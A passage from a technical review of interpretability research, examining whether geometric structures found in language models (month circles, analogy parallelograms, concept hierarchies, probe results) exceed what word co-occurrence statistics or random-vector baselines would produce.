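| OpenLLaMA, 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In all four families, the threshold followed the highest chance level across layers. After calibration, the trend disappeared or reversed where that level grew at least as fast as the raw score, but remained in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster. When the researchers chose the middle or last layer in advance, the calibrated trend had the same sign as the raw trend in every family. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

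The reply also has weaknesses. Shi and colleagues predicted before running the test that calibration would also weaken the trend in Pythia, but it did not. They also expected LLaMA-1 to keep its upward trend if they calibrated each comparison between layers before taking the maximum, but the trend still reversed, to −0.88. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. Debiased CKA might have resolved the disagreement, since its chance level is zero in every layer, but Gröger and colleagues found that calibration lowered its trend from 0.65 to −0.01, while Shi and colleagues found changes of at most 0.06. These results are not directly comparable, because Gröger and colleagues ranked all the models together by capability and Shi and colleagues ranked each family separately by size.

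The trend in neighbour overlap is better supported than the trend in CKA, since it remains after calibration in both papers, but it depends on how researchers prepare the vectors. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before scaling each vector to length 1. With clipping, neighbour overlap at the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models had a trend of 0.84. Without it, Shi and colleagues found a trend of −0.92, and the trend in CKA also reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00. A permutation does not remove this dependence, because the shuffled vectors are prepared in the same way as the real ones.

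### What a permutation null can and cannot test

Shuffling breaks every link between two representations at once, so a score above the permutation threshold is evidence only that they are related in some way. This is a low bar for trained models, and all 204 pairs of vision and language models in the study by Gröger and colleagues cleared it at the 5% level, with both CKA and neighbour overlap. The dispute over convergence concerns how the size of the scores changes as models grow, not whether the models have anything in common.

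A similarity score above chance shows that two representations are related, but not what they have in common. If one representation encodes only word length and another only word frequency, their similarity matrices correlate because frequent words tend to be short. On 5,000 words, this correlation could easily exceed that of every shuffle, even though neither representation contains anything about meaning. A language model's hidden states and FastText vectors can have far more in common, including spelling, frequency, part of speech and the words that tend to occur nearby.

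A restricted shuffle can exclude some of these explanations. If a researcher exchanges vectors only between words of similar length and frequency, the shuffled scores still include any agreement those two properties produce, and the observed score has to exceed it. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles whenever items come in groups, since items from different groups are not interchangeable. But the method controls only for properties the researcher thinks of and can match. Co-occurrence is especially hard to match, because words with similar meanings also tend to appear in similar contexts, and a shuffle that kept the contexts alike would leave few words to exchange.

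## What structure word co-occurrence produces by itself

Shuffling cannot easily hold word co-occurrence constant, but researchers can derive the structure of vectors that reflect only co-occurrence. These structures include parallelograms that complete analogies, circles of months, and rough maps, all of which have also been found in language models.

### Pointwise mutual information

Raw counts are a poor measure of association, since common words occur near everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

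$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}$$

Here P(w,c) is the share of all pairs of nearby words in the corpus that consist of *w* and *c*, and P(w) and P(c) are the shares that contain each word. Suppose a corpus yields 1,000,000 such pairs, of which 1,000 have *cat* as the central word and 500 have *vet* as the neighbour. If words were paired at random, the expected count for *cat* and *vet* together would be 0.5. If the actual count is 20, the ratio is 40 and the PMI is log 40, or 3.69. *Cat* may occur near *the* more often, say 66 times, but if the expected count is 60, the PMI is only 0.10. PMI is negative for pairs that occur together less often than expected, and minus infinity for pairs that never occur together.

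### Word2Vec as matrix factorisation

Word2Vec never computes PMI, but Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that its skip-gram version approximates a table of PMI values. If a pair of words occurs A times in the text and the program draws it B times at random, the skip-gram losses for that pair, with *s* as the dot product of its two vectors, add up to

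$$A\log(1+e^{-s})+B\log(1+e^{s})$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives e^s = A/B. With *k* random words for each true neighbour, B is *k* times the count expected by chance, so the best value is

$$s=\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)-\log k$$

For *cat* and *vet* with k = 5, the PMI minus log k is 3.69 − 1.61 = 2.08. Multiplying the two sets of vectors that Word2Vec learns therefore reproduces the PMI table minus a constant.

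This holds exactly only if the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to reach its own best value. The table for a vocabulary of 25,000 words has 625 million entries, far more than 300-dimensional vectors can fit exactly. Levy and Goldberg showed that the approximation then gives more weight to frequent pairs, but they did not show which approximation results. The least-squares fit to the PMI table is a poor guess, because the huge negative values of pairs that rarely occur together dominate it.

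Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found the compromise by simplifying the loss. Near s = 0 both of its terms are almost quadratic, and the minimum of the quadratic version lies at 2(A−B)/(A+B) instead of log(A/B). In terms of probabilities, this gives a normalised co-occurrence matrix:

$$M^\star_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

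The entries of M* are close to PMI for weak associations but always lie between −2 and 2. *Cat* and *vet* get 1.90, and a pair that never occurs together gets −2. The researchers also gave each word one vector instead of two and weighted all pairs equally. Training then means making the table of dot products as close as possible to M*, which has a known solution in terms of eigenvectors.

An eigenvector of M* is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by M* only rescales. The factor is its eigenvalue, λ. If φ_μ(i) is the entry for word *i* in the eigenvector with the μ-th largest eigenvalue, the *d*-dimensional vector for that word is

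$$w_i=\left(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,\phi_1(i),\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\,\phi_2(i),\ \dots,\ \sqrt{\lambda_d}\,\phi_d(i)\right)$$

up to a rotation. Training that starts from very small vectors learns these patterns one at a time, with the largest eigenvalues first. On Wikipedia, the first three roughly correspond to biography, government and geography.

Karkada and colleagues checked the simplifications by comparing Word2Vec with vectors computed directly from the counts. They used 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, 10,000 words and 200 dimensions. The last two columns show the correlation with human similarity ratings on two standard word lists.

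| Vectors | Analogies solved | MEN | WordSim353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Leading eigenvectors of M* | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Least-squares fit to PMI, negative values set to 0 | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Least-squares fit to PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

A table of pair counts and one matrix calculation come within two points of Word2Vec on analogies. The study did not test GloVe. Neither derivation covers CBOW or subwords, so the account is only approximate for the released FastText files.

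### Analogies as parallelograms

In static vectors, *king* − *man* + *woman* often lands closest to *queen*. *Analogies Explained* (2019) proved that such relations follow when vectors factorise the PMI matrix, and gave explicit error terms. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive them from an assumption about words. Each word is a list of attributes with the value +1 or −1, such as royal or not and female or not, and each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. In the simplest case, sharing a value on attribute *k* multiplies the chance rate of co-occurrence by 1 + s_k, and differing on it multiplies the rate by 1 − s_k. The logarithm in PMI turns this product into a sum:

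$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j)=\text{constant}+\sum_k\gamma_k\,\alpha_i^k\alpha_j^k,\qquad \gamma_k=\tfrac12\log\frac{1+s_k}{1-s_k}$$

where α_i^k is the value of attribute *k* for word *i*. Apart from the constant, the eigenvectors of this table are the attributes themselves. Take a vocabulary of four words, with *s* equal to 0.6 for royalty and 0.2 for gender. *King* gets the vector (0.83, −0.45), *man* (−0.83, −0.45), *woman* (−0.83, 0.45) and *queen* (0.83, 0.45). *King* minus *man* plus *woman* is then exactly *queen*. With more attributes the relation still holds exactly, provided there are at least as many dimensions as attributes.

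Korchinski and colleagues tested the theory on Wikipedia counts for 10,000 words, with 19,544 analogies in 13 families. As predicted, vectors built from the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratio solved more analogies than vectors built from the ratio itself. When the researchers set the entries for every pair in a family to zero (*king* with *queen*, *man* with *woman* and so on), accuracy on that family fell only slightly. According to the model, the drop is small because the relation between *king* and *queen* is also present in how both words co-occur with the rest of the vocabulary. With *d* attributes there are 2^d words, and removing the pairs changes one entry per word, a disturbance of size about 2^(d/2). The leading eigenvalues are of order 2^d, so for 8 attributes the disturbance is about 16 and the eigenvalues are around 256.

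### Why the months form a circle

Months differ by their position in the year, which a short list of yes-or-no attributes can't capture. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that, after correcting for each month's frequency, how often two months occur together depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. For example, April and May are about as strongly associated as October and November. In Wikipedia, the association falls roughly exponentially as the interval grows.

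Number the months from 0 to 11 and let c_m be the entry of M* for two months that are *m* apart. The year wraps around, so c_11 equals c_1. Every row of the 12 × 12 table is then the row above it shifted by one place. Multiply this table by a cosine that completes *k* cycles a year, with the value cos(2πkj/12) for month *j*. The result for month *i* is

$$\sum_{m=0}^{11}c_m\cos\frac{2\pi k(i+m)}{12}=\cos\frac{2\pi ki}{12}\sum_{m}c_m\cos\frac{2\pi km}{12}-\sin\frac{2\pi ki}{12}\sum_{m}c_m\sin\frac{2\pi km}{12}$$

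The last sum is zero, because an interval forwards and the same interval backwards have equal associations but opposite sines. What remains is the original cosine multiplied by

$$\lambda_k=\sum_{m=0}^{11}c_m\cos\frac{2\pi km}{12}$$

The cosine is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ_k. The same steps work for the sine, so for each k from 1 to 5, the cosine and sine have the same eigenvalue.

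Suppose the association is 1 for a month with itself and halves with each month of distance. The eigenvalues are 1.98 for one cycle a year, 0.98 for two, 0.61 for three, and less for the rest. The constant pattern has an eigenvalue of 2.95, but centring removes it because it gives every month the same number. The two leading coordinates of month *j* are proportional to cos(30°·j) and sin(30°·j), so the twelve months sit at equal steps around a circle, in calendar order. The next pair of coordinates completes two cycles a year and bends the circle into the saddle shape that appears in three-dimensional plots.

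Real counts come close to this. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) reports eigenvalues of 2.17 and 1.59 for the first pair and 0.88 and 0.76 for the second, from 17 million words of Wikipedia. The eigenvalues within each pair differ because real months are not perfectly interchangeable. May differs most from the others because *may* is usually the verb, and it occurs 19,115 times in that corpus, about six times as often as other months. Keeping only the 3,129 uses next to a number or another month raised the cosine between predicted and actual month vectors from 0.90 to 0.96.

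### Years and maps

Historical years do not wrap around, so their vectors form an open curve instead of a closed loop. The Wikipedia vectors that Karkada and colleagues computed follow the predicted curve, with kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that those years do not fit the pattern of other years. The theory predicts the shapes of the waves and their relative sizes, but usually not their absolute size, partly because it assumes that M* has no negative eigenvalues, while the real matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

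For places, geographic distance takes the role of time. The researchers assigned each pair of the 48 contiguous US states an artificial association that depended only on the distance between their centres, then compared the leading eigenvectors of these associations with those of real word vectors. In both cases the leading patterns change slowly across the map, so nearby states get similar values. Together these patterns work as rough coordinates, which is why a linear probe can recover locations from them. The agreement is qualitative, because the states are unevenly spaced and there is no exact formula. Barenholtz notes that Louwerse and Zwaan had already recovered the relative locations of cities from word statistics in 2009. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) extends the account to hierarchies such as *organism*,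 *animal* and *bird*.

### A circle without the months' own counts

The derivation above uses only the associations between months, but the circle appears even without them. Karkada and colleagues built M* for 25,000 words from 2.72 billion tokens of Wikipedia, then set all 144 entries between months to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance. The months still formed a circle in the right order in 1,000-dimensional vectors computed from the altered matrix. The dot products between the month vectors came close to the deleted values.

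The information comes from seasonal words. *Ski* occurs more often near *December* than near *August*, and *beach* does the opposite, so two winter months share neighbours and end up close together. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to recover the order. Adding the number words from *one* to *seventeen*, which have no season, was not. As with analogies, the leading eigenvalues grow with the number of words that share the pattern, while the deletion affects a fixed number of entries.

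Researchers might test whether a language model has inferred the calendar by removing every sentence that mentions two or more months from its training text, then checking whether the trained model still represents the months in a circle. The co-occurrences left in the text would predict the same circle, so finding it would not show that the model had inferred the calendar.

### The same geometry in language models

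Karkada and colleagues looked for these shapes in Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter Google language model. They used prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and took the hidden state at the last token. The months formed a circle and the years an open curve, both close to the predictions. The leading patterns for US states also resembled the predicted ones, both in Gemma and in EmbeddingGemma, a 308-million-parameter model that produces one vector per text. The evidence is mainly visual comparison of predicted and observed plots, so it shows that the leading components are similar but does not measure how much of the hidden states the theory explains.

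The plots show some of what the co-occurrence account leaves out. Gemma splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar vectors although they are a century apart. For the states, the strongest pattern in Gemma separated two-token names, such as *New York*, from the rest, and the researchers excluded this pattern from the comparison.

Context also changes the geometry. When the prompt was only the word *May*, Gemma's representation of it lay off the circle in every layer. When the prompt made clear that *May* was a month, the distortion faded in later layers. A static table with a separate entry for the month would also place May on the circle, so context is needed only to choose the sense.

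It is less clear why pairwise counts should shape a network that processes whole passages. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* gives a partial answer. It reports that the average attention between words across a corpus correlates strongly with how often they occur together. So, on average, the attention layers mix in information from the same neighbours that determine static vectors.

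### Use and origin of the geometry

Pair counts alone can produce a circle of months, a map or a parallelogram, so finding one of these in a language model does not by itself show any mechanism beyond pairwise word statistics. The circle still accurately represents the calendar, because months co-occur as they do when people write about a world with seasons.

Language models may still use this structure. Engels and colleagues (2025) reported causal evidence that language models use their circles for days and months. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a more indirect relation in Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors for months also form a circle. To find the month six months after August, a model could rotate halfway around that circle. Llama instead adds six and eight to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The features it uses for the sum repeat every 2, 5 or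 10 steps, which suits decimal addition, rather than every 12. Llama uses the same mechanism for other cyclic concepts. Finding this algorithm required studying the computation itself, because the shape of the month vectors would have suggested rotation.

A language model may also have reached the same geometry in another way. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, derive parallel directions from the task of predicting the next token. In their model, a context such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles some attributes of the next word and leaves others open, such as whether it is *king* or *queen*. If one context settles gender as male and another settles it as female, then for every pair of words that differ only in gender, the first context must favour the male word and the second the female word. The researchers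 prove that, if the context vectors are held fixed, gradient descent on a simplified version of this problem turns the vector differences within all such pairs towards a single direction, so that *king* minus *queen* becomes parallel to *man* minus *woman*.

Unlike the model of Korchinski and colleagues, this argument does not require attributes to affect word frequencies independently. Jiang and colleagues generated the dependencies between attributes at random in simulations, and parallel directions still emerged. Some of the theory's predictions also held in LLaMA-2. Since both mechanisms produce parallelograms, finding parallelograms in a model is not enough to tell which mechanism produced them.

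## Concept hierarchies tested against random vectors and co-occurrence

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) reported that the vector for a narrow concept such as *bird* is the vector for the broader concept *animal* plus a component perpendicular to it. They also reported that the vectors for a set of categories, such as *mammal*, *bird* and *fish*, form the corners of a polytope, such as a triangle for three categories or a tetrahedron for four. Researchers have tested these claims against random vectors and vectors built from word co-occurrence. Some of the evidence would look the same if the model's vectors were random. The rest reflects real structure, but the co-occurrence vectors have it too.

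### Concept vectors in the output layer

In its last step, a language model takes the dot product of the final hidden state with the output vector of every token in its vocabulary, then converts the results into probabilities for the next token. Each token's output vector is the same in every context, so in that respect these vectors resemble static word embeddings.

Park and colleagues define a concept vector by the effect of adding it to the final hidden state. Adding the *animal* vector should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between *dog* and *parrot*, or between two words that are not animals. All animal words must therefore have the same dot product with the *animal* vector. All other words must share a second value, which becomes zero with a suitable choice of origin. From this definition the researchers prove that

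$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{bird}}-\ell_{\text{animal}})=0$$

The difference between the two vectors shifts probability between birds and other animals, and adding the *animal* vector must leave that balance alone.

The proof requires a particular way of measuring angles. The researchers approximate it by whitening the output vectors, which makes their variance equal in all directions. The right angles disappeared when the vectors were centred but not whitened.

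The concepts come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by "is a" relations. A concept's words are all the words below it in WordNet, along with their plurals, tenses and capitalised forms. Gemma-2B, the predecessor of Gemma 2 2B, has 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. The researchers kept the 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts that had at least 50 words in that vocabulary. Results for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

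If μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the whitened vectors of a concept's words, the estimated concept vector is

$$\ell=(u\cdot\mu)\,u,\qquad u=\frac{\Sigma^{\dagger}\mu}{\|\Sigma^{\dagger}\mu\|}$$

where Σ† is a generalised inverse of Σ. This variant of linear discriminant analysis favours directions in which the concept's words have a high average and vary little. If the words vary equally in all directions, ℓ is simply their mean, μ.

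In the most direct test, the researchers estimated each concept vector from 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members of the category and 0 for other words. Held-out members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the tokens, held-out members also scored close to 0. Words in the same WordNet category therefore share a direction in Gemma's output vectors, which would not happen with random vectors.

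Another test is weaker than it looks, because vectors with no meaning could pass it. Adding the vector that leads from *plant* to *animal* raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, while the log-odds of reptiles over mammals changed by only −0.06. But the researchers estimated the concept vectors from all the words, including those they then tested. Suppose every token had a random vector perpendicular to all the others. The average of the animal vectors would still have a positive dot product with each animal word, and the dot product would be the same for *lizard* as for *horse*. Adding that average would raise the odds of animal words over plant words without changing the odds of reptiles over mammals.

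### The same pictures from nonsense

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the plots with categories that have no natural hierarchy. An earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, shows the word lists, which came from ChatGPT. One nonsense category begins with *toaster*, *penguin*, *jelly*, *cactus* and *submarine*. Another set groups emotion words under headings such as joy and sadness.

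The nonsense categories produced the same right angles and polytopes as the real animal categories. The animal categories also produced them when Golechha and colleagues replaced Gemma's output vectors with random ones. The abstract of *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* calls the original results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

Part of their argument is that if a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening would make all its output vectors perpendicular, apart from a small effect of centring, whatever the model had learned. Gemma has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so its vectors cannot all be perpendicular. But most pairs can be nearly perpendicular, since the cosine between random vectors in 2,048 dimensions has a standard deviation of only 0.022.

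A short calculation shows how far this argument goes. Let G be the matrix whose rows are the *k* whitened vectors, each with *d* dimensions. Whitening means that GᵀG equals *k* times the identity matrix. The squared dot products over all pairs, counting each vector with itself, then add up to

$$\|GG^{\top}\|^2=\|G^{\top}G\|^2=k^2d$$

so they average *d*, and the squared lengths also average *d*. If all the vectors are equally long, the squared cosines average 1/d, the same as for random directions. The typical size of a cosine after whitening is thus no evidence of what a model has learned. But whitening does not determine which words are similar, and held-out birds can still lie close to the *bird* vector.

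The argument about polytopes is simpler. Three vectors form a triangle unless their end points lie on a line, and four form a tetrahedron unless their end points lie in a plane. The end points of random vectors in 2,048 dimensions almost never do either. The vector for one random category is also unlikely to fall inside the polytope formed by the others (their convex hull). Golechha and colleagues cite a theorem implying that this would require on the order of 2¹⁰²⁴ categories. Finding four animal categories at the corners of a tetrahedron is therefore not evidence about how the model represents animals.

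The size of the polytope may be more informative than its shape. A commenter on the shorter post worried that ChatGPT's nonsense was not random enough, so they drew tokens at random from Gemma's vocabulary. These also formed polytopes, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. The mean of *n* perpendicular vectors of equal length is 1/√n as long as each vector, so a random category of 100 words has a vector about a tenth as long as a single token's. The animal categories probably have longer vectors because their words share a component that averaging does not remove. The paper's theory also predicts that the words of each category gather at its corner, but in Gemma they do so only loosely.

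### Why nested categories give right angles

Unrelated concept vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other because the space has many dimensions. This alone does not explain the claim about hierarchies, that a parent vector is perpendicular to the difference between child and parent. If a parent vector *x* and a child vector *y* were perpendicular, then x·(y − x) would equal −‖x‖², which is negative, not zero. The right angle in the hierarchy claim arises because the child's words are also the parent's words.

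To see this, give every token a vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to all the others, and let a concept be the mean of its members. If the parent P has *p* words and the child C consists of *c* of them, then

$$v_P\cdot v_C=\frac{c}{p\,c}=\frac1p,\qquad v_P\cdot v_P=\frac{p}{p^2}=\frac1p$$

and therefore

$$v_P\cdot(v_C-v_P)=0$$

The categories can contain any words. Park and colleagues themselves give an example in which the child category contains *dog*, *sandwich* and *running*, and the parent category adds *France*, *scientist* and *diamond*. Both dot products are 1/6, so the angle is exactly 90 degrees.

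The critics' own example represents each category by the sum of its vectors, but it works only with the mean. They invent a hierarchy of letters in which *a*, *b* and *c* are "bleggs" and *a* alone is a "lant". With sums, the dot product of blegg and lant is 1 and that of blegg with itself is 3, so the identity fails (1 − 3 = −2). With means, both dot products are 1/3 and the difference is zero. The argument therefore depends on averaging, and the estimator in the original paper does something close to that.

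When concept vectors are means of token vectors, part of the result holds even if the token vectors are not perpendicular. If the children divide up the parent's words without overlap, the parent's vector is the average of the children's vectors, weighted by their number of words. The dot products between the parent's vector and the differences between each child's vector and the parent's must then average zero, with the same weights, for any token vectors, so only their spread around zero depends on the model.

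### The replies and the added controls

One of the paper's authors agreed in the comments on the shorter post that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and pointed to a new version of the paper with several more. A commenter who had been examining the paper with Euan Ong agreed with the critics and predicted that random output vectors and made-up hierarchies would give much the same results. Ong became a co-author of the longer critique, which tested that prediction.

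The first of the added baselines replaces a concept's parent with a randomly chosen concept. The cosine between the parent and the difference was then far from zero. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the right angles were not merely a by-product of high-dimensional space. But perpendicular token vectors behave in the same way. If the random parent has *p* words and contains none of the child's *c* words, the dot product of the two concept vectors is 0 instead of 1/p, and

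$$\cos(v_P,\;v_C-v_P)=\frac{-1/p}{\sqrt{1/p}\,\sqrt{1/c+1/p}}=-\sqrt{\frac{c}{c+p}}$$

Random vectors would give a right angle for true parents and a clearly negative cosine for random parents, as Gemma does. With 10 words in the child and 30 in the random parent, the cosine would be −0.5. The random-parent control removes both the overlap between the word lists and the relation in meaning, so it cannot show which of them caused the right angle.

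A better control keeps the hierarchy and shuffles the output vectors among the tokens. The right angles remained, as expected from the algebra. Park and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping word lists are enough to explain this result and give a similar derivation. They then drew a separate 70% sample of words for each concept, so that the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's. The cosine fell to about −0.2 with the shuffled vectors but stayed close to zero with the original ones.

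The same algebra accounts for the −0.2. The two samples have 0.7p and 0.7c words and share about 0.49c of them. The dot product of parent and child is still 1/p on average, but that of the parent with itself rises to 1/(0.7p). Working through the lengths as before gives approximately

$$\cos(v_P,\;v_C-v_P)\approx-\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{p/c-0.4}}$$

This is −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child and −0.19 if it has three times as many. Sampling unrelated vectors therefore produces a value near −0.2. The drop is largely absent for Gemma's real vectors because the words of a category share a component that appears in any large sample of them. The control is good evidence that random vectors do not explain everything. Like the test with held-out words, it mostly detects that members of a category resemble one another.

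Similarities between concepts show the same division. In Gemma, siblings such as *mammal* and *bird* had similar vectors, but shuffling made them nearly perpendicular. Parents and children remained similar after shuffling. The algebra predicts this too, since the cosine between a parent and a child inside it is √(c/p), or 0.5 when the child has a quarter of the parent's words. Similarity between siblings with no words in common is therefore evidence of shared meaning or usage, unlike similarity between parent and child.

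In the reply, the author also disputed the critics' result for joy and sadness. The critics had claimed in a plot's caption that sadness was perpendicular to the difference between sadness and joy. According to the reply, the plot used only the vectors for sadness and for emotions in general, so it contained no estimate of joy. Using the critics' own word lists, the author found a cosine of 0.68 between sadness and that difference, and 0.22 between joy and sadness. The 0.68 is unremarkable, because the cosine between a vector and its difference from a perpendicular vector of equal length is 0.71. The 0.22 is about ten standard deviations above zero for random vectors in 2,048 dimensions, which suggests that joy and sadness are slightly similar, as expected for two kinds of emotion.

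The critics had expected the vectors for opposite concepts to point in opposite directions. They report that the paper's authors replied by email that some contexts make both *sad* and *joy* more likely, so their vectors need not be opposed. The critics remained concerned about what this means for steering a model from one emotion towards the other.

### Hierarchies from co-occurrence

Words that belong together in WordNet also tend to occur together in text, so a static word embedding could contain the same hierarchy. Nava and Wyart derive its form from the normalised co-occurrence matrix M*, whose leading eigenvectors approximate Word2Vec. They assume that the association between two words depends only on the number of steps between them in the WordNet tree, and that it is positive and falls with distance. In Wikipedia, the average association falls roughly exponentially:

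$$f(d)=1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d}$$

It averages 1.97 for a word with itself, 0.57 at one step, 0.17 at two, 0.05 at three and 0.01 at four, though individual pairs vary.

Take a tree of seven words, in which *organism* branches into *plant* and *animal*, *plant* into *flower* and *tree*, and *animal* into *bird* and *fish*. Consider the pattern that gives *bird* the value 1, *fish* the value −1 and everything else 0. Multiplying it by the table of associations gives f(1) − f(1) = 0 for *animal*, which is one step from both, and f(4) − f(4) = 0 for *flower*. The results for *organism*, *plant* and *tree* are also zero. For *bird* it gives f(0) − f(2) = 1.80, and for *fish* −1.80. The pattern is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.80. Similar calculations for the other patterns give the following leading eigenvalues:

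| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All seven words positive | 3.47 |
| *Plant*, *flower* and *tree* against *animal*, *bird* and *fish* | 2.71 |
| *Bird* against *fish* | 1.80 |
| *Flower* against *tree* | 1.80 |

The split between plants and animals comes before the finer splits because it involves more words. Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds for a tree of any depth in which every branching point has two branches and all end points are at the same level. The first eigenvector is positive for every word and depends only on the word's level. Every other eigenvector either depends only on the level or contrasts the two branches below a single word and is zero elsewhere. The main contrast below a word has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of the main contrast below any word at a lower level. The embedding's dimensions therefore separate broad categories before narrow ones.

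### The test in Word2Vec and Gemma

The researchers tested this on nouns that are single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary and have one clearly preferred sense, which left 11,735 words. They computed Word2Vec-style vectors directly from Wikipedia counts, keeping 2,048 dimensions to match Gemma-2B, and compared them with Gemma's whitened output vectors. They sampled up to 5,000 trees under each of 21 root words. Each tree had 15 words and three levels of branching.

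For each tree, they computed the table of dot products between the 15 word vectors and compared its leading eigenvectors with the predicted ones. Eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues can mix freely, as *bird* against *fish* can with *flower* against *tree*, so the researchers compared the spaces that the first *k* eigenvectors span:

$$g(k)=\frac1k\,\|U_k^{\top}V_k\|^2$$

The columns of U_k and V_k are the first *k* measured and predicted eigenvectors, respectively. The score g(k) is 1 if the spaces they span coincide, and it averages k/15 for a random space, or 0.2 for k = 3. The researchers sum g(k) − k/15 over all values of *k*, which gives 7 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one.

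Both sets of vectors matched the prediction much better than the same vectors shuffled across the whole vocabulary. They also beat a stricter shuffle, which keeps a tree's 15 vectors and their similarities but changes which vector belongs to which word. Gemma's output vectors also beat both baselines without whitening. A power law worked too, so the results did not depend on the exponential form. Smaller trees of seven words allowed 144 roots, and the match beat the stricter shuffle for most of them.

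This result answers the objection about random vectors. If the vectors were random, shuffling them among positions in the tree would not change the score on average. The algebra of nested categories does not apply either, because the test compares the vectors of individual words rather than averages over overlapping lists.

Nava and Wyart also repeated the right-angle test from Park and colleagues, with 70% samples, on Gemma and on artificial vectors built from the exponential formula. For both, the cosines were close to zero for true parents but not for randomly chosen ones. This contrast does not refute the objection because, as in the original paper, a parent that shares no words with the child gives a negative cosine even among random vectors. A control in their appendix that shuffles the vectors among the words is more useful. The true pairs again stayed near a right angle and the shuffled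 ones did not, although the artificial vectors varied more than Gemma's.

Vectors that contain only an association that falls with distance pass the test that random vectors fail, so a right angle between parent and difference is not evidence that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchies. Nava and Wyart go further, writing that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their experiments show that co-occurrence can produce the geometry, but not that it is the only cause in Gemma, whose output vectors come from training on next-token prediction. They acknowledge that their theory does not yet cover learning in transformers, the type of network behind these models.

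It is also unclear how much of this applies inside the model. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* that the method of Park and colleagues covers only the output layer and single-token concepts, so it cannot test whether a model places *Babe Ruth* among baseball players. Nava and Wyart examined middle-layer hidden states in Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, using single words or short phrases as prompts. The match with the predicted hierarchy was better than after shuffling, but much weaker than in the output vectors.

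## Decoding experiments with random vectors and untrained networks

A probe can tag parts of speech with about 90% accuracy from random word vectors, even though they contain no information about grammar or meaning. It can do this in two ways. With enough dimensions, it can fit any labels on its training items. If the same words appear in the test, it can also give each word its most common training label.

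### Fitting arbitrary labels

Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each of *n* items to label it +1 or −1. A linear probe fits these labels if it has weights *w* and a constant *b* such that

$$w\cdot h_i+b=y_i,\quad i=1,\dots,n$$

where h_i is the *d*-dimensional vector of item *i* and y_i is its label. These are *n* equations with d + 1 unknowns. If *n* is at most d + 1 and the vectors are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), a solution exists for every possible set of labels. The probe then scores 100% on its training items. The same holds for numbers, so a probe for latitude could reach an R² of 1 on its training items even if someone had shuffled the latitudes.

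A classifier only needs to put each item on the correct side of a boundary, so it can often fit more than d + 1 items. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that, of the 2^n ways to label *n* points in general position, a linear probe can separate

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

For the four corners of a square, this gives 14 of 16 labellings. The two exceptions give one label to one diagonal pair of corners and the other label to the other pair. Half of all labellings are separable when *n* = 2(*d* + 1), which is 8,194 items for 4,096-dimensional hidden states, and nearly all are separable when *n* is well below that. The sentiment probes in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* were trained on 900 sentences at a time with BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, so a linear probe could have separated practically any labelling of those sentences, and its training accuracy is no evidence about the vectors.

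### Memorising the usual label

Random vectors also allow a probe to remember words. Give *n* words random vectors e_i of length 1, label each word +1 for noun or −1 for verb, and build a crude probe by adding the noun vectors and subtracting the verb vectors. Its score for training word *j* is

$$w\cdot e_j=y_j+\sum_{i\neq j}y_i\,(e_i\cdot e_j)$$

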